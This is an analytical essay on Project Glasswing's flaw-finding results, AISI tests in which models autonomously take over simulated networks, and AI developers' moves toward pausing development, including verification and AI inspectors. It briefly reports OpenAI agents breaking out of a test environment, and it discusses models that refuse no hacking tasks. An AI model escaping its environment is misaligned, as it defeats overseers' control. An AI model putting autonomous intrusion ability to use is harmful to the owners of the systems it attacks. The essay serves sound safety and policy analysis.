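Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6.

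Fixing flaws had become harder than finding them, because people still had to confirm that each flaw was real, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic warned that the period in which AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them is dangerous, because attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws.

The best public figures on repairs cover open-source software that Anthropic itself scanned. The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard quoted on an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and the later figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

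| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed just over three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, or about two if half the outstanding reports needed no repair. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Even after a repair is published, it protects only the users who install it. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, leaving thousands unchecked.

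Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

In October Anthropic reported a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Project Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic called this an undercount because it had survey data from only some of the partners. But the total includes verified flaws whether or not anyone repaired them, so it is weak evidence of how much safer the partners' software became.

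### Disputes over the results

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's figures against Anthropic's own ledger of individual flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the November ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, 208 more than in September. Some of the difference may be due to delay, because Anthropic withholds details of a flaw until a waiting period ends. If the dashboard is right, Garrity was wrong to think that repairs had stalled. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

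The severity ratings also look too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of one group of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. According to Anthropic's May update, outside reviewers, or occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent were serious.

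Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributed to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have repaired the important ones in time, but the count alone does not show which.

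In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Mozilla's results are some evidence against his claim about finding flaws, although they compare different versions of Firefox. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, but most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than finds them.

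Anthropic says it keeps unrepaired flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. It follows the industry's custom of waiting up to 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair, before releasing details. Until then, it publishes a coded fingerprint of each flaw so that outsiders can later confirm that the details have not changed. But the fingerprints did not help anyone judge the programme in its first months, when Anthropic was getting most of the publicity.

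### How soon others caught up

AISI tests hacking ability on "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders.

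| Reported | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Anyone, from late July | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average |
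| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards | Took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run, with safeguards off |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, from November | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three newer ranges |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows it exactly matching Mythos Preview's earlier result. The newer version of Mythos Preview was already better, but Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was only a few weeks. OpenAI must have been far along with GPT-5.5 before the announcement, so Anthropic could not have stopped OpenAI from catching up by keeping quiet. TechInformed reported that four publicly available closed models had finished the range by July. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on it than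 Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview.

Open-weight developers took longer to catch up. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further than any earlier open model, but Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April and the leading American models were now averaging 28.5.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level. The release came seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and five months after Anthropic's June forecast, slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected. AISI did not have to remove any safeguards, because the model refused none of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according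 to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had tried to limit the model by removing hacking-related material from its training while keeping its general coding skills. The model still matched Mythos 5 at hacking, though it might have been even better without this change. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that abilities carry over from one task to another, and it suggests that leaving one subject out of an AI's training may not be enough to make it safe.

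### Defences against the next model

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

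Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models ran without safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start. So the test does not show that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

A defence can quickly become obsolete. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led AISI's results on The Last Ones in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successors completed it in every run that finished. A company that tested its network against the best model of the summer could have concluded that the network was safe, and been wrong by the autumn. Repairs made with Mythos Preview remain useful because they permanently fix the flaws it found, but a later model may find flaws that it missed.

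### Organisations left out

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. The rest could install their suppliers' fixes, but they could not use the model to examine software they had written themselves. The named launch partners were also mostly large companies that already had security teams.

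Anthropic replied that a general release would also help attackers, and that in May no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent that misuse. By October it could offer other vetted security teams different levels of access. In one test on Claude Opus 5.5, its safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users, 46 for teams approved only for defensive work, and none for teams permitted to test systems by attacking them. The head start therefore gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards and its partners time to repair software.

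Defenders may need to do some of what the strict setting blocks. Open-source maintainers had a different complaint, because many of them got more work before they got much help. Anthropic responded with a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, but they then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves. Garrity objected that this moved the burden onto the people the programme had promised to help.

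Restricting access to Mythos had some value because it gave people time to repair flaws before rival models could find them. A flaw repaired in May was no longer there for Kimi K3.1 Pro to find in November. The delay would have helped much more if people had repaired more than an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Some commentators thought that restricting access was pointless. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argued that Mythos belonged to a class of abilities that would spread, and pointed to similar work at OpenAI and at the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models were already very useful to attackers. Both were right that Anthropic could not contain the ability.

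### The effect on the US government

The announcement also reached officials who could regulate every developer. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the announcement appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation, and the announcement helped bring about the US executive order of 2 June 2026. This resembles Critch's alternative to a protective act, in which a developer's demonstrations win outside support for regulation.

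Government attention also hindered defenders. Later that month the administration used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. The suspension did not slow Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July.

### A powerful model with a limited release

Mythos Preview is an imperfect example of a scope-limited AI. Anthropic restricted only who could use it and for what. The model itself was general-purpose, and Anthropic had not given it modest goals or removed its dangerous abilities. The company also kept building stronger versions, so this is not an example of a developer slowing down.

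A more limited model might have achieved less. In Firefox, Opus 4.6 had found fewer than a tenth as many flaws as Mythos Preview. The skill that made Mythos Preview so useful to defenders also made it unsafe to release, which fits the argument that an AI strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to harm them. But the 2,100 repairs that companies made with Opus 4.7 show that a weaker, publicly available model could do a good deal of the defensive work, at least where the owners of the code were ready to act.

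Project Glasswing also dealt with an easier problem than an unbounded AI would pose. Its partners were repairing their own software, and each repair protected against any attacker, human or machine, who tried to use that flaw. An unbounded AI could look for a flaw that nobody had repaired, or attack people by means other than software. The programme probably reduced the harm from other developers' AIs in one domain and gave defenders some months to prepare, but there is no sign that it lowered the rate at which rivals arrive (*r* in the earlier calculation).

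## What developers and governments have done about acting alone

Anthropic did not slow down for Project Glasswing, but during 2026 the leading developers began to say that they should slow down, nearly always on condition that their rivals did the same. Developers give up little by saying this, so the sacrifices they make while their rivals are free to continue are better evidence of whether anyone will accept unilateral restraint.

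### Safety promises with an exception for rivals

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the safeguards they intend to have in place before they develop or release a dangerous model. Some of these frameworks allow exceptions based on what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

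The exception makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get a dangerous model from one company, a second company's safeguards will not stop many of them. The exception makes less sense for an AI that might escape its makers' control, because a second such AI adds to the risk of disaster.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its framework, a promise not to train an AI unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors continued. But if every developer promised only to match the others' safety efforts,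 they could all keep the promise without improving those efforts.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honour earlier promises to pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reprints his letter, which quotes OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" if a model's abilities became critical, until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI had just applied its critical rating to GPT-6 Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions but did not begin an extended pause, and it released Astra in early September. OpenAI can say that by then it had the safeguards its promise required, but it also decides whether those safeguards are strong enough.

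### Offers to slow down together

In June, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI might soon design and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and said it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did too. It wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

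Gan estimates that one lab out of three, acting alone, could achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement that acting alone would achieve "much less", but not with Kaplan's claim that stopping alone would help nobody.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and says OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories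 disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, checking that it keeps its commitments.
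- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. The other two steps depend on agreement.

Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is the same as the LessWrong argument for experiments, except that Amodei thinks they only recently became informative.

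Two days later, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had also backed the call. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to join a verified pause, but Amodei, its chief executive, now doubts that such a pause can happen.

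### What the companies gave up

OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July. Axios reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved. This restraint was unilateral, since no rival had agreed to do anything in return, but it was partial and temporary, and OpenAI was responding to its own accident. The case shows that a leading company can stop some training quickly, but it is weaker evidence that one would do so to prevent an accident.

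Anthropic's steps in November were more deliberate. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists them:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately.
- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks.
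- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved.
- Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until it improves the software that detects misuse.

Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is a short version of the testing period in the earlier calculation, because Anthropic studies a new system during that time while restricting what it may be used for. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposes.

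The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss of control by 84 days. He also assumes no capability progress happens during the waits, which is generous because Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models.

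The six-week delay probably hurts Anthropic more, because the company could lose its lead, at least for a while. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in hacking ability Anthropic led OpenAI by only a few weeks in the spring.

### The case for stopping anyway

Some people think a company should stop capabilities research even if its rivals continue. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others choose. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that it is irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading lab, and that if one person or lab stops, others will find it easier to stop too. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is.

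In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, Irving thinks developers have reached the high-risk range, where a developer benefits from slowing down for a while even if no rival follows. In August, Mowshowitz did not agree, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

Häggström argues on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without waiting for guarantees from competitors. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", known in this debate as SURA. Amodei could answer that if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, the catastrophe might arrive at almost the same time, with fewer careful people among those leading AI development. Häggström's principle settles what to do only if stopping would delay the catastrophe.

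The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but he stayed. People with similar information and similar fears can disagree about whether leaving helps. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he gave up his job, but it is little evidence that leaving slows the race, since Anthropic can hire someone else.

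The milder argument is that restraint sets an example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants mention the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to be careful but also to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that the example works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

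Outside evaluation is the best recent example of a practice that spread. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and 17 days later six companies signed an accord that called for independent outside auditors. But the accord followed a summer of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, which gave every signatory its own reason to agree. Auditors are also fairly cheap. Anthropic postponed a major training run too, which is costly, and nobody has yet followed that example.

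### What statements reveal about motives

Some critics attribute these actions to self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators so that rules written in the name of safety would hold back its rivals. Leo Fan, who founded a verifiable-computing startup, told the Miami Herald that a pause only a few labs could implement looks less like a public good than a competitive moat. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the old charge of "doom marketing", that Anthropic advertises its products by saying how dangerous they are. Anthropic published its June essay days after filing to sell shares to the public.

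Other accounts of the commercial interest are less hostile. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees Amodei's policy proposals as partly a way to reassure investors and strengthen Anthropic's position. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

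Most public statements cannot show whether a company is acting out of fear or for competitive advantage, because either motive would lead it to call for a common slowdown. The two motives should, however, lead companies to support different rules. A company that wanted protection from small competitors would prefer rules that they could not afford to follow. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies, and the law he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That counts against the simplest version of the moat theory, in which Anthropic wants rules that keep out small competitors, but it does not rule out a wish to slow OpenAI, which is also at the frontier.

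A company's lobbying can reveal more about its position than its essays do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI later signed the accord that called for voluntary audits. A company that opposes mandatory audits and accepts voluntary ones may just dislike badly drafted laws, but it also remains free to back out later.

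The employees' letter gives a small clue about whether concern inside the companies is genuine. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when 267 of 1,134 were anonymous. Those people could not have signed to improve their reputations, so at least some of the concern is probably genuine, although they also risked very little by signing.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's November restraint, so investors did not treat it as a serious sacrifice. They may have expected the delays to be short, or thought that caution would attract customers. Neither explanation is much evidence of what Amodei believes, because he could sincerely support a decision that was also profitable.

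### Whether China would pause

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any slowdown. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, acting on Bessent's belief could make it true, as with the two countries in Tan's model.

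Even if Bessent is right about China, America might still be able to pause. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow down for a limited time and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. During the slowdown, China might slow down too, or political conditions might change enough for an agreement.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how far such a lead would allow a developer to slow down. In his model, the follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by absorbing the leader's. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. To match the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take a year, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader. On these assumptions, the leader could slow to about 13 per cent of full speed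 without ever losing its lead, but the lead would shrink, leaving less time for a pause later.

In Gan's example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

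All these results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for instance through a defensive intervention. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after the same 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent. So even if two governments cooperate for two years and make the leader's AI much safer, most of the danger will remain unless something also makes the follower's AI safe or stops it.

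The kind of slowdown also matters, because a rule that works well in a world with one country may be the wrong one to adopt alone. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow companies down late, when the danger is greatest and researchers have smarter AIs to help them. One of its proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Gan finds that if the follower is racing, this kind of lag lowers the risk from the leader's AI but raises the global risk, because the leader slows down just when the follower can catch up at a high level of ability. Rules that reserve computing power for other uses spread the delay more evenly.

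### Attempts to bind everyone

The US government's main response to the summer's incidents was voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
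- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and puts no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which suggests the public wanted more than the accord provides.

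Competition law may hinder companies that want to slow down together, because an agreement among rivals to develop their products more slowly can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about this already discourages cooperation on safety. In early September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The Associated Press reported that two weeks later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A company that slows down by itself makes no agreement, so the law may discourage only joint restraint, which would work better than slowing down alone.

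The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests that the US government approve an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions from competition law. The companies would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to verify compliance, and follow a common procedure for delays. Hammond admits that the agreement would leave out China, which he would deal with after solving the problem at home.

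Congress could impose a rule on American companies whether or not they agreed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but only the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and China might need only a year to catch up if America halted development. Claims Journal reported in November that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models.

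The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not publicly about how fast to develop it. In September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, and China's account said that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline would help one government understand an accident reported by the other, but it would not reveal a training run that the other government wanted to hide.

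### Checking that a rival has stopped

Any agreement to pause needs a way to tell whether each party has paused. Anthropic says this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A party that cheats may also take the lead from those that paused. Governments have verified difficult agreements before, including the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, but they took decades to build the inspection systems and the trust. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

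The AI Futures Project describes four rules that a government could impose on its own companies, and each gives inspectors a different job.

| Rule | What inspectors check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains a new model | Companies can store up data to train on later |
| At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | How each company uses its chips | Companies can disguise development work as customer use |
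| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | What people use each newer model for | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Each company's risk stays below a cap, such as 1% a month | How dangerous the company's work is | Risk estimates are subjective, and companies will press for low ones |

The group thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough within one country, with protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties for cheating. An agreement between countries would need more, because a government can hide things that a company can't. Inspectors might attach monitoring devices to data centre networks, or modify the equipment so that it can run existing models but not train new ones. They would also have to look for "dark compute", meaning undeclared chips outside the agreement. The group wants governments to test all this before they need it.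 Anthropic's evaluators can help with that testing now, whether or not its rivals copy the idea.

Gan calculates how good the monitoring would have to be. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it early enough, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent.

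That standard is low. At the start of a pause, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up, inspectors would meet it even if they took 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan's formula implies that reducing that rate to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would agree to pay for.

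The standard also rises during the pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the agreement, so a secret programme that started later could catch up faster.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month) | Most that both countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
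| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. If both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

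Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project's longer-term plan includes a five-year pause, which would outlast every version of the agreement described here. Whatever the exact numbers, a pause becomes easier to break over time if chips keep accumulating. An agreement that also restricted new chips would slow this down.

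### Limited AI as an inspector

Of the changes Gan tries, cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost extends the agreement from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the first day. A limited AI could plausibly reduce the cost, because much of an inspector's work is reading. For example, auditors enforcing a rule about which models may do AI research would have to classify what people asked each model to do. Anthropic's search for security incidents this year covered far more transcripts than any team of auditors could read.

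An AI inspector might also make governments more willing to be inspected. Gan's costs include only the resources that monitoring uses, but rivals often reject arms control because inspectors would learn their secrets. The AI Futures Project notes that people can shut down an AI and wipe its memory, which they can't do to a human inspector. An AI could read a company's confidential records inside a sealed data centre, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased. It would need confinement and restricted outputs, two of the limits that early LessWrong discussions proposed for making an AI safe, and these limits would make it useful to a rival.

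Each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that the inspector would report violations by AIs as readily as violations by people. The inspector could read only the records it received, so a separate system would have to search for undeclared data centres.
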